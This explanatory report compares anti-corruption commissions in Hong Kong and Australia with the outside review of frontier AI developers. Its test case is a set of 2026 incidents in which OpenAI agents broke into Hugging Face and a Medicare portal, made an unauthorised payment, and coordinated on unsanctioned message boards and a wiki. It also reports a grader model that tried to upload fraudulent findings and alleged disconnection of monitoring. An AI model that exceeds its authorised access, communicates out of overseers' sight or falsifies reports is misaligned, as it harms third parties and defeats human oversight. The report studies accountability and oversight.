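# Standing investigative bodies with compulsory powers for frontier AI developers

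## What a standing investigative body is

A standing investigative body is a permanent public body whose main job is to find out what happened when something has gone wrong. Its compulsory powers let it require people to testify and hand over documents, with legal penalties for those who refuse. In Australia, the kind with the longest record is the anti-corruption commission, which investigates corruption and serious misconduct in public office. The federal government, the six states and the two main territories have each set one up. Accident investigators such as the US National Transportation Safety Board are also standing bodies, though they look for causes and leave it to others to assign blame.

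Governments created the commissions to watch public officials. Whether a similar body could investigate the private companies that build the most advanced AI systems depends on what the existing commissions can do and why people thought they were needed.

### Five ways to find out what went wrong

Five kinds of investigation can follow when an organisation goes wrong. The details vary from country to country, but the usual pattern is this:

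| | Who starts it | What it can compel | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off public inquiry | The government, which also writes the terms of reference (the questions the inquiry may pursue) | Usually testimony and documents, within those terms | A report with recommendations, after which the inquiry dissolves |
| Police investigation | The police, on a complaint or a suspicion of crime | Searches and seizures, usually under a warrant; suspects can generally stay silent | Evidence for a prosecutor |
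| Regulator's inspection | The regulator, on a schedule or after a report of trouble | Records and entry to premises, from the firms it supervises | A finding on compliance, which can lead to an order, a fine or the loss of a licence |
| Hired auditor | The organisation itself, sometimes because a law requires an audit | Normally nothing; the contract settles what the auditor sees | An opinion or report for the client |
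| Standing investigative body | The body itself, after a complaint or referral or, in many cases, on its own motion | Testimony under oath, documents and entry to premises, within the limits of its statute | Findings of fact, often public, with recommendations and sometimes a referral to prosecutors |

The first column matters because a government that orders an inquiry also sets its scope, and a company that hires an auditor has a say in what the auditor examines. A standing body with an own-motion power can open an investigation without a complaint or referral, so it does not have to wait for a government or company to start one.

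Compulsory powers vary in strength, and a difficult question is whether they should extend to making suspects give information about themselves. This was disputed when Hong Kong's 1971 bribery law was drafted. Where there were reasonable grounds to suspect an offence, the law let the Attorney General authorise a police officer to inspect a person's bank accounts, safe-deposit boxes and books. The Attorney General could also demand a written statement from anyone who knew the facts, which in the first draft included the suspect. The British government's legal advisers objected that this would force people to incriminate themselves, which they considered a breach of a fundamental British principle, and the final law let the suspect ignore the demand. The *Second Report of the Commission of Inquiry under Sir Alastair Blair-Kerr* (1973) recounts the dispute and recommends removing the exemption.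 Many Australian commissions can now question suspects under compulsion.

### Hong Kong, 1974: taking the work away from the police

The Hong Kong Government's *ICAC* fact sheet notes that before 1974 the police enforced the bribery laws through their own Anti-Corruption Office. This was awkward because the police were also the main subject of the complaints. A government advisory committee reported in 1961 that nearly half of all corruption complaints concerned the force, and that people were afraid to make them. The committee still reluctantly left the office within the police, because its members worried that civilian investigators might also become corrupt, with no larger organisation to discipline them or move them to other duties.

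The arrangement broke down over the case of Peter Godber, a chief superintendent of police who controlled more than HK$4.3 million. *Robust Watchdogs, Toothless Tigers, or Kangaroo Courts?* (Ng and Gray, 2024) puts his fortune at about six times his total net salary over more than 20 years of service. The Attorney General gave Godber a week to explain the money, and during that week, on 8 June 1973, he left Hong Kong. According to the official history by the Independent Commission Against Corruption (ICAC), which was created as a result of the affair, students led a mass rally in Victoria Park, and the government appointed a senior judge, Sir Alastair Blair-Kerr, to hold an inquiry.

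Part of Blair-Kerr's task was to consider whether the police should keep the Anti-Corruption Office, and his report sets out the arguments on both sides. The Commissioner of Police was emphatic that they should. He argued that nobody else in Hong Kong had trained investigators, that a separate bureau would lose the force's records and intelligence, and that a small bureau could hardly investigate itself if corrupt people infiltrated it. Those who wanted separation replied that officers do not like investigating colleagues, and that a junior officer might later have to serve under a senior one he had investigated.

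Blair-Kerr was unconvinced by several of the arguments for separating the office from the police. He found no evidence that the office had failed to pursue Godber thoroughly. He also seriously doubted that the public would tell a new agency more than they told the police. Over eleven months of 1961, the police had received 422 corruption complaints, while the civilian advisory committee had received 28 despite repeated publicity. But he accepted that people had lost confidence in the police on this subject, fairly or not. One senior official told him that the arguments for keeping the office in the force were largely organisational, while those for removing it were largely political and psychological. Blair-Kerr agreed, and made no firm recommendation either way.

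The inquiry made no recommendation on whether the new body should be separate from the police, although ICAC's later account, *Godber's Downfall*, says the government adopted the inquiry's recommendations and then founded the commission. The Governor, Sir Murray MacLehose, chose separation. He told legislators in October 1973 that the "conclusive" argument was public confidence in a unit separate from every government department, including the police. In this founding case, the familiar claim that the police could not investigate themselves was therefore mostly about trust, and nobody had shown that an outside body would catch more people.

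The new commission opened in February 1974. It could search and seize, in some cases without a warrant, detain people without charge and restrict what they did with their property. Ng and Gray find these powers closer to British colonial emergency powers than to those of any Australian commission today. The commission's remit covered private business as well as government, and it reported to the Attorney General, who decided whether to prosecute, according to the British foreign ministry's background note *Corruption in Hong Kong* (1978). Its first important task was to bring Godber back. England extradited him in early 1975, and a court sentenced him to four years in prison.

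Similar bodies existed before Hong Kong's commission. New York City had a Department of Investigation from 1873, and Singapore had an anti-corruption bureau from 1952, though it had little power until 1959. Hong Kong officials studied the Singapore bureau in 1968 and admired it. Of the three, Hong Kong's commission is the one whose powers and origins bear on what Australia did next.

### New South Wales, 1988: an inquiry that does not dissolve

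Australia usually responded to police corruption with public inquiries. In Queensland these repeatedly failed, and Ng and Gray, drawing on work by Paul Bleakley, count four inquiries there before one changed anything. The Gibbs Inquiry of 1963–4 could examine only specific allegations about the police commissioner, his colleagues and a Brisbane hotel. It let many of the officers under suspicion join the team that gathered the evidence, and it found no evidence of police involvement in vice at the hotel. The Lucas Inquiry of 1976–7 was much more critical of the police and recommended sweeping reforms, but politicians and police were free to ignore them. After the Sturgess Inquiry of 1984–6, the state premier and the police commissioner admitted they had not read its report.

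The fifth, the Fitzgerald Inquiry, did succeed. It began with narrow terms too, but the government widened them to cover organised crime going back to the 1970s, and the inquiry could offer witnesses indemnity from prosecution. By the time it reported in 1989, both main parties had promised to carry out its recommendations. One-off inquiries can therefore succeed, but they depend on a government willing to let them investigate and then to act, and Queensland had waited a quarter of a century for such a government. Fitzgerald recommended setting up new bodies to oversee the reforms, and Queensland gave the resulting Criminal Justice Commission a permanent role in keeping corruption down.

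New South Wales had already legislated. Nick Greiner's Liberal and National coalition won the 1988 election partly on a promise to deal with corruption. When Greiner introduced the bill for an Independent Commission Against Corruption, he could list a minister in jail for bribery, a former chief magistrate in jail for perverting the course of justice, a former police commissioner before the courts and a former deputy commissioner facing bribery charges. He wanted the commission to have the powers of a royal commission, the most powerful sort of public inquiry, and his reason is still the main argument for compulsory powers. The Australia Institute's *Lessons from the NSW ICAC this watchdog has teeth* quotes him calling corruption a secretive and "consensual crime", with no obvious victim willing to complain. Police who rely on complaints may therefore never receive one.

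The act took effect in March 1989. Ng and Gray say that the New South Wales commission, though often described as a copy of Hong Kong's, was not strictly one, although experts compared the two closely while parliament was considering the bill. One difference was whom each commission answered to. In Hong Kong the Governor appointed the commissioner, according to the Hong Kong Government's *The Independent Commission Against Corruption Ordinance 1974* (1974), a legal report on the founding law. The New South Wales commission was to be independent of the government of the day and accountable to parliament, and it sent its reports to parliament rather than to a minister. No minister wrote its terms of reference case by case, and it did not shut down when a case ended.

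### How the model spread

Western Australia first tried a weaker version. In 1988 it set up an Official Corruption Commission, which a royal commission into the state government's ruinous dealings with a group of businessmen later dismissed as a "post box" for complaints. A second royal commission, into the police, found that the body's successor also lacked sufficient powers. The state did not create its current Corruption and Crime Commission until 2004.

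The other governments waited years to follow. A federal body began work in 2006, but it covered only two law enforcement agencies at first and later five. Tasmania followed in 2009, Victoria in 2011, South Australia in 2012 and the Australian Capital Territory in 2018. The Northern Territory adopted South Australia's model after an inquiry reported in 2016. The National Anti-Corruption Commission, which covers the federal public sector, was the last to open, in July 2023.

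Ng found in *Anti-Corruption Commissions* (2026), a study based on 58 interviews, that the first four states set up their commissions in a crisis, while later governments mostly did so because they had pledged to in an election or were copying their neighbours. John Rau, then South Australia's attorney-general, told Ng that there was "zero evidence" of entrenched corruption that the police could not handle, and that the government set up a commission to undercut the opposition. Nobody expected a commission to find much in the Australian Capital Territory either, but the acting commissioner there, John McMillan, says that serious problems have since come to light. McMillan has an interest in saying so, and most of Ng's interviewees have run, overseen or helped to create such bodies. Still, the two cases together suggest that the absence of a scandal is poor evidence about what an investigator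 would find.

Governments are still reorganising standing investigative bodies. The Northern Territory Government's *Integrity and Ethics Commissioner Act 2025* page describes how the law merges the territory's commission with its ombudsman, information commissioner and health complaints commissioner under one independent office. The main parts of the law took effect on 1 June 2026, according to the Northern Territory Government Gazette's *Integrity and Ethics Commissioner Act 2025 Commencement Notice* (2026).

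### Broad, specialist and limited commissions

Ng sorts the Australian commissions into three models. A broad commission investigates more than public sector corruption. Victoria's also covers police misconduct, and those of Queensland and Western Australia cover serious or organised crime as well. The specialist model divides the work among separate bodies, as in New South Wales, which has one for public sector corruption, another for police misconduct and a third for organised crime. A limited commission lacks powers that the others have. Since parliament amended its act, South Australia's can no longer hold public hearings or open investigations on its own initiative, and Tasmania's cannot intercept telephone calls.

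"Broad" and "specialist" describe an agency's scope, while "limited" describes how little it can do within that scope. The labels therefore do not quite belong on one scale, and a commission could in principle be both broad and limited.

The people who have run these bodies disagree about how broad their remits should be. Stephen O'Bryan, a former head of Victoria's commission, recalled ministers and officials pressing it to do more about the police without offering more money, which would have meant doing less about everyone else. Bruce Barbour of Queensland's commission values the wide remit because data from across the public sector show where the risks lie. Peter Johnson, who heads the New South Wales police watchdog, thinks that a force of about 17,000 officers with a troubled history justifies its own agency. Hardly anyone defends the limited model as strongly. Several interviewees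 doubted that South Australia's commission, which one of them called "neutered", could still do its job.

### From public office to private AI companies

Most of these bodies can investigate only the public sector. Hong Kong's commission has covered private business from the start, but Australian governments have been slower to extend their commissions' powers that far. In March 2026 the Parliament of Victoria debated whether the state's commission should be able to investigate private subcontractors, but the proposal covered only corrupt conduct with a substantial connection to government funding.

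Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws define the group by the computing power used in training, by revenue, or by both. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm, or acts outside what its developer authorised. The definition is deliberately wide enough to include cases where nobody was hurt but the system acted without permission, as OpenAI's agents did in the 2026 incidents that this report uses as its test case.

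Some of the reasons for having a commission seem to apply to private AI companies with little adjustment. The developer holds most of the evidence about an incident, and outsiders may not know there is anything to complain about. Other parts of the case fit less well. In a bribe, at least two people know what they did and have reason to hide it, whereas an AI incident may have no culprit, and the engineers may be as puzzled as anyone. Questioning them under oath could establish what they knew and when, but would not necessarily explain why the system acted as it did. This leaves open which parts of a commission would carry over to AI companies and which would need replacing.

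## The OpenAI agent incidents of 2026 and who investigated them

During 2026, AI agents (systems that work through long tasks on their own) went beyond their instructions, communicated with one another without permission and broke into other organisations' computer systems while OpenAI was training or testing them. Two of the break-ins led to most of the investigations. In June, an agent broke into an Australian government website for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not hear of it until September. In July, agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

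Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems and that it suspected an autonomous AI agent. On 21 July, OpenAI acknowledged that the agents involved were its own. Both dates appear in a letter from the office of Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026).

The US had no standing body to investigate the incidents. OpenAI investigated itself, invited two research groups to examine part of the evidence, and received letters from members of Congress. The Australian government reviewed the Medicare breach. Everyone outside the company depended heavily on what OpenAI was willing to hand over.

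### OpenAI's own review

OpenAI had the fullest access to the staff, systems and records involved. OpenAI says its investigation was meant to reconstruct what the agents did, understand why the safeguards failed and prevent a recurrence. The company brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. The resulting 37-page technical report came out on 26 August, according to Fortune (2026).

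One difficulty was the volume of data. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reported that by early October the company was using AI models to search about 50 petabytes (50,000 terabytes) for other possible incidents, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. It had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. OpenAI had therefore published its August report on one incident before it knew how many others there had been.

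Using AI models to check other AI models also carries a risk. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes a case from 6 October in which one of OpenAI's automated graders tried to upload fraudulent reports about its findings in an evaluation.

### Six days on OpenAI's premises

Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis of the agents' behaviour on the same day as OpenAI's report. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, and Redwood is an independent research group. Much of what the public knows about the terms of their work comes from the analysis itself, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

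Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR investigated the incidents with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who was on contract to METR. They agreed the scope with OpenAI on 29 July and spent six days on its premises over three visits, the last on 15 and 16 August. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them roughly $400,000 worth of free model use for the analysis.

OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the records they read dated from 7 July or later, which may be why some accounts give the scope as a single week. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a short summary for Redwood's site, Greenblatt (2026) himself describes 7–13 July as the period OpenAI defined.

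The company said the start date was 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems that day, and the end date was 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place then. The investigators found support for the end date but could not check the start date, because whether a model had gained such access earlier was outside their scope.

The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together and whether the test itself encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question. The other six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind.

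The review excluded the agents' use of unauthorised message boards during training since May, the further compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, and any attacks that the agents may have coordinated on targets other than Hugging Face. The investigators also agreed not to assess how training had produced the behaviour, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or the quality of its own investigation and planned repairs. An anti-corruption commission would normally start with the conduct of the people in charge. This review almost entirely excluded that and dealt with the conduct of the agents.

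Within those limits, OpenAI was forthcoming. It first supplied about 285 transcripts (records of an agent's actions and written reasoning), which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators noted in their drafts that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The investigators then traced a random sample of 100 messages and concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators also spoke in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers.

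The investigators could not run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. That is a sensible precaution with a dangerous system, but it ruled out experiments on how the model would have behaved in other circumstances. METR also could not analyse the model's training data. It wants outside experts who investigate serious incidents to be able to run the models and analyse the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

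The three investigators could not have read more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words long, in six days without AI help. They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had powered about 5% of the attacking agents. METR reports that the model made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and that they could not rule out deliberate deception by the model.

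OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the report. Citing intellectual property, it limited the investigators to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning and removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they point out.

Pressure to preserve relationships with developers was less visible but may have mattered more. In a footnote, the investigators write that METR's work depends on strong working relationships with companies. They knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and they say this concern affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but readers cannot tell where it made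 a difference, and investigators who rely on developers for future access always have some reason to be lenient.

### Letters from Congress

On 31 July, while the outside review was under way, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee jointly requested a briefing in a letter (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). They were concerned that the agents had overcome OpenAI's controls and that the company had apparently failed to notice in real time.

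Casar's letter of 10 August went much further. It carried 29 signatures and 23 numbered questions, and it asked OpenAI to publish the logs of the incident by 24 August. It asked when the company first learned of the attack and whether anybody had warned it beforehand. It also asked how often in the past year an internal model had acted outside its authorised boundary, and how many of those events OpenAI had disclosed to anyone.

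OpenAI replied on 31 August but did not provide the logs. According to Casar (2026), it pointed to already public material: a talk at the Black Hat security conference, a blog post, the METR and Redwood report, and technical reports from Hugging Face and the software company JFrog. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June but did not describe or count them.

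Casar called the response "insufficient" and listed what was missing. OpenAI had not said how many times its models had reached the internet without authorisation, what had happened to the credentials and data the agents took, or whether staff or agents had disconnected monitoring systems in earlier tests, as news reports alleged. It also had not named any law enforcement or other government agency with which it had shared information. Casar's letter does not mention any reason from OpenAI for withholding the logs.

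Casar also objected that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was no substitute for public release. The criticism of the review's scope is fair, but publishing everything is a doubtful remedy because raw logs of a successful attack could contain live credentials and techniques that others could copy. Letting an investigator read the logs in confidence would avoid that problem, but none of the letter writers could send one.

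By early September, outside researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German wiki, written over several weeks by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The discovery was a further reason to doubt that the review had covered enough, because METR and Redwood had agreed not to examine whether the Hugging Face attack belonged to a broader pattern.

In a letter on 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, asked whether OpenAI had denied METR and Redwood any information, why it had limited the dates, and whether it had given them data about the wiki (Blumenthal, 2026). He asked for answers by 24 September and argued for mandatory outside audits under his own bill.

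Congressional committees can issue subpoenas, but these letters were all requests, so OpenAI could choose which questions to answer. After the wiki case became public, Fortune (2026) reported that Congressman Pat Ryan, who had signed the August letter, said OpenAI had refused to answer the letter's questions about similar cases.

### What OpenAI chose to disclose

OpenAI said it had not disclosed the wiki activity because it classified it differently from the Hugging Face attack. It treated the attack as a security incident, with a conventional response and public disclosure. It saw the wiki activity as another instance of misalignment, meaning behaviour that a model's developer did not intend, and SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI thought it had already documented the problem in its research. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*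 relays a less flattering account from Reuters, in which OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki activity for weeks and hid it while they dealt with Hugging Face. A spokesperson said the company's legal team had not discouraged an investigation.

Whichever account is right, whether outsiders heard about the case depended on an internal label. No US law required OpenAI to disclose it, according to Fortune. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report on the wiki, which European law may have required, but would not say when it arrived.

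On 16 September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a voluntary system for tracking, investigating and disclosing misalignment, and reported on six cases from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, reported that OpenAI was also rolling out a new process for staff to raise safety issues internally.

Forlini counted 19 cases that OpenAI had published by 16 October. The earliest dated from January, but most had happened in May or June and stayed undiscovered or undisclosed for months. In one, a model made an unauthorised payment on 26 June from a cryptocurrency wallet it had found, and OpenAI discovered the payment in September.

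The public has probably learned more from the pledge than from the congressional letters. But OpenAI still decides what qualifies and what to leave out. At least one published case concerns a government website that OpenAI did not name. An outsider would probably struggle to reconcile 19 cases with more than 100 notified organisations, although the figures need not conflict, since one case can affect several organisations.

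### The Medicare breach and Australia's rapid review

The Medicare case has the best public record of who knew what and when, because Australia's minister for government services tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. The minister released them on 23 November after a senator asked for them. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used them to reconstruct the sequence:

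| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | An OpenAI agent with the task of researching medical spending breaks into the Medicare statistics portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach internally, after a retrospective review of past agent runs |
| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public |
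| 11 September, 2.12pm | The agency's security staff see the email during a daily sweep of the inbox |
| 15 September | They confirm that the vulnerability exists |
| About 19 September | The news reaches the Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute, nine days after the email |

OpenAI sent its email twelve weeks after the breach, and had the incident on record for the last four of those weeks. The Australian government then took more than a week to pass the news to the people who coordinate its response. In the email, OpenAI said its review had found no evidence of access to patient-level records or personal information, and offered a briefing with supporting evidence.

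The published timeline gives the government's side, in places to the minute, but has no entry for what OpenAI did between 12 August and 10 September. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected, Information Age reported. He said that its response "was not good enough" and that it had learned to notify people even with partial information.

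Kwon also agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not sent the email. Without the email, there might never have been a complaint, as with the bribery that worried Nick Greiner.

The government's formal response was the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*. It describes OpenAI's engagement since the first disclosure as constructive, but finds that the initial timing and method of disclosure were "inadequate". It also criticises the government, whose procedures worked for malicious attacks but were not designed to recognise this new kind of incident, so nobody considered the wider policy implications early on.

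The review recommends that the government consider mandatory reporting, with deadlines, of misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents, and explore ways to support timely reports. It also recommends closer exchange with frontier developers, including secondments and technical placements, and continued efforts to attract their research, training and safety work to Australia. PM&C presents attracting this work as a way to gain leverage over the companies, but it could easily give the companies leverage over the government, since a government courting a company's investment has a reason not to antagonise it.

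The review mainly examined whether the government was prepared, so it was poorly suited to finding out why the agent broke in or why OpenAI waited. Its approach relies on cooperation, backed by duties to share information, because developers can see the most of what their models do. OpenAI and Anthropic, a rival frontier developer, both told the parliamentary inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting, and the government plans AI safety legislation for 2027. A reporting duty would have helped only after 12 August, because OpenAI had gone almost eight weeks before then without recording the breach and could not have reported what it had not noticed.

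### METR at Anthropic

In its next large project at a developer, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research rather than a particular incident. The project is relevant to investigations because METR had far more time and access than it had at OpenAI, but Anthropic still controlled what METR could publish.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the arrangement as "employee-like access". The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews, studied internal data on computing power, staffing and AI use, and took no payment. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024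 and October 2025.

Readers saw much less of the evidence behind that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it had the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

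Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In October, it had said more broadly that some safety information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore lets evaluators see the material and publish reasoned conclusions about the risks.

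This argument is serious because METR was studying what makes AI research go faster, and a full account might have helped other companies speed up their own. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and a reader cannot tell which reason explains any particular deletion.

METR could still disagree with its host in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR based this view partly on a private version of the risk report and extensive other non-public data, so readers cannot fully check it against Anthropic's.

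## What a commission may investigate, how it chooses cases and how long they take

The members of Congress who wrote to OpenAI struggled to get information, but anti-corruption commissions usually receive thousands of reports a year. Many of these reports are about matters outside the commissions' powers, and the commissions can investigate very few of the rest.

### From referral to decision

Anyone can report suspected corruption to Australia's federal body, the National Anti-Corruption Commission, by web form, phone or post. The commission calls these reports referrals. The heads of federal agencies, and the officials who receive whistleblowers' reports, must refer suspected corruption that could be serious or systemic. The commission can also take up a matter on its own initiative.

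Nearly all referrals to the National Anti-Corruption Commission come from the public. Its *Annual Report 2024–25* (2025) records 2,271 referrals that year, of which 2,139 came from the public and 107 from agencies under their duty to report. The commission started only three matters on its own initiative that year, and 13 of 5,465 in its first two years. This own-motion power may still matter a great deal in a case that nobody else wants to raise.

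Staff first check whether a referral involves a federal public official and raises a corruption issue. If this is unclear, the commission can open a preliminary investigation to find out. By October 2023, the commission had excluded 61% of its first 1,494 referrals as outside its jurisdiction, according to The New Daily's *Staffing, purchasing key corruption claims* (2023).

The commissioner then has several options. The commission can investigate alone or jointly with another agency, refer the matter to the agency concerned, with or without supervision, or take no action. It keeps its own investigations for conduct that could be serious or systemic, and the commissioner can reconsider a decision at any time. The annual report and the commission's *Monthly update November 2025* (2025) give these totals:

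| Federal commission, July 2024 to June 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Referrals received | 2,271 |
| Assessments of referrals finished | 2,004 |
| Preliminary investigations begun | 33 |
| Corruption investigations begun | 14 |
| Corruption investigations finished | 10 |

The commission therefore began one corruption investigation for every 162 referrals. This rate is rough because an investigation may begin in a later year than the referral that led to it. Referrals have continued at a similar pace. The commission's *News and media releases* page shows 864 referrals between July and 11 November 2026, with 31 corruption investigations under way.

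Kenya's Ethics and Anti-Corruption Commission recommends a much higher share of the reports it receives for investigation. In 2024–25 it received 4,183 reports, found that 1,846 fell within its mandate and recommended those for investigation (Mosoku, 2025, *EACC received 4,183 corruption related cases in 2024/2025 financial year*). That is 44%, close to the 39% of early Australian referrals that passed the jurisdiction check. The two commissions differ mainly in what happens after that check, and some of the difference is probably due to how cases are counted, since a recommendation to investigate is not the same as an open investigation. The Kenyan commission had 838 cases under investigation during the year.

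A rate of 0.6% could mean that the Australian commission receives many weak complaints, or that it is too reluctant to investigate. The cases it did pursue give some support to the first explanation. Of the first 24 preliminary investigations it concluded, 22 found no corruption issue, according to its briefing paper, *The Commission at 20 months*. By late November 2025 it had also finished 11 full investigations. It closed ten once it was clear that it would not find corrupt conduct, and made a corruption finding in the other, according to its *NACC opening statement* (2025) to parliament.

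Those results provide little information about the referrals the commission turned away, and it has had to reverse at least two of those decisions. It initially refused to investigate the referrals from the royal commission into Robodebt, a welfare debt-recovery scheme. It also turned away a referral about federal grants. Michael West Media, a critic of the commission, reported in July 2026 that the commission had spent two years reviewing that decision before concluding that the referral did raise a corruption issue.

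### Sending cases back

Jaala Hinchliffe, who ran the earlier federal commission for law enforcement agencies, told Ng that these bodies can usually investigate only "a tiny percentage" of the allegations they receive. She thought the important skills were choosing the right cases and dropping a case as soon as it was clear there was no corruption. Bruce Barbour of Queensland's commission said that the agency where a less serious matter arose is usually best placed to deal with it, if it has suitable systems. In November 2026, the federal commission was running 31 investigations itself and overseeing or monitoring 32 by other agencies.

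Referring complaints back to the agency concerned saves money but can leave a complaint with the people it is about. Victoria's commission refers the great majority of complaints about the police back to the police. Ng describes a 2022 report by the state's inspector on a woman known as Emma, who had complained about how the police responded to family violence by an officer. After the commission referred her complaints, police at a station that had worked with the officer leaked her plan to escape, which put her life in serious danger.

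*The adequacy of the legislative framework for the Independent Broad-based Anti-corruption Commission* (2025), a report by the Parliament of Victoria Integrity and Oversight Committee, recommends that the commission give complainants its reasons for a referral, and that the law bar referrals to any police investigator with a conflict of interest. The committee also wants the commission to be able to attach conditions to a referral and review the investigation that follows.

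### What counts as corrupt conduct

A commission cannot investigate conduct, however serious, unless its statute defines it as corrupt. The federal law covers officials who breach public trust, abuse their office or misuse official information. It also covers anyone who adversely affects an official's honest or impartial work.

Victoria's rule is narrower because conduct must also amount to a "relevant offence", meaning an indictable offence under a statute or one of four common-law offences, such as bribery of a public official. The committee recognises that this sets a standard of seriousness and gives people accused of corruption some legal certainty. The police union told the committee that the definition was fit for purpose. Victoria's commission disagreed, saying it could not investigate broader failures of governance or some serious or systemic behaviour that was unethical but not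 criminal.

In New South Wales, a disciplinary offence can be enough for the commission to investigate. The New South Wales commission told the Victorian committee that it would probably not have investigated a former premier of its state under Victoria's definition of corrupt conduct. The Victorian committee recommended dropping the requirement for an offence. South Australia has moved in the opposite direction and ties corruption to a list of offences in other laws.

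Even a broad definition can leave unexpected gaps, as the High Court showed in *Independent Commission Against Corruption v Cunneen* in April 2015. The New South Wales commission was investigating an allegation that Margaret Cunneen, a senior Crown prosecutor, had advised her son's girlfriend to fake chest pains after a car accident so that the police could not test her for alcohol. Cunneen denied it. The alleged advice had nothing to do with her work as a prosecutor, so the commission relied on a part of its act that covered conduct by any person that "could adversely affect" how public officials, in this case the police at the accident, carried out their functions.

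The judges held, by four to one, that the commission had no power to investigate. They read the phrase as covering conduct that could make an official act improperly, but not conduct that only made an official's work less effective. A police officer who believes a lie may reach the wrong result but is still acting honestly. The commission's reading would have made a great many ordinary crimes count as corruption because they involved deceiving an official.

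The ruling also put the commission's past work in doubt, because the commission had used the wider reading in other investigations. In May 2015 the New South Wales parliament passed a law validating the work done on that basis before the judgment. In September, after a review by a panel that included a former chief justice, parliament amended the definition of corrupt conduct. The commission could now investigate certain kinds of wrongdoing by outsiders that could impair public confidence in government, even if no official had acted improperly. These included collusion between bidders for public contracts, fraud to obtain certain licences and dishonestly obtaining public money. The commission still could not investigate an ordinary lie to a police officer. Parliament also limited findings of corrupt conduct to serious cases.

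### When private companies come within reach

A commission can generally investigate private companies and individuals only over their dealings with government. Under the federal law, people who provide services to government under contract count as public officials, and the commission can investigate others if they try to corrupt a public official. On 20 August 2026, after an investigation by the federal commission, a court convicted and sentenced a senior manager of a renewable energy technology company in a case concerning an attempted bribe of $20,000, according to the commission's *Monthly update September 2026* (2026).

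Outsourcing makes the boundary harder to draw. In Victoria, it is unclear whether the commission can investigate alleged corruption in publicly funded projects that private companies carry out. The committee recommended giving it the power to "follow the dollar" to subcontractors on such projects.

The break-in by OpenAI's agent at the Medicare statistics portal would probably fall outside the federal commission's remit. The agent interfered with a government system, but nothing in the public record suggests that it led any official to act dishonestly or with bias. The commission could investigate OpenAI over its dealings with government, for example if the company bribed an official or if its staff committed misconduct while providing services under a federal contract. It could not normally investigate decisions about how to train a model or when to disclose an incident.

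### How long it takes

The federal commission aims to assess 80% of referrals within 90 days, and reported that it did so for 86.5% in 2024–25. That figure counts only completed assessments. Another 440 had been open for more than 90 days, and counting them as late lowers the rate to about 71%. The commission acknowledges in its annual report that the measure does not give a complete picture.

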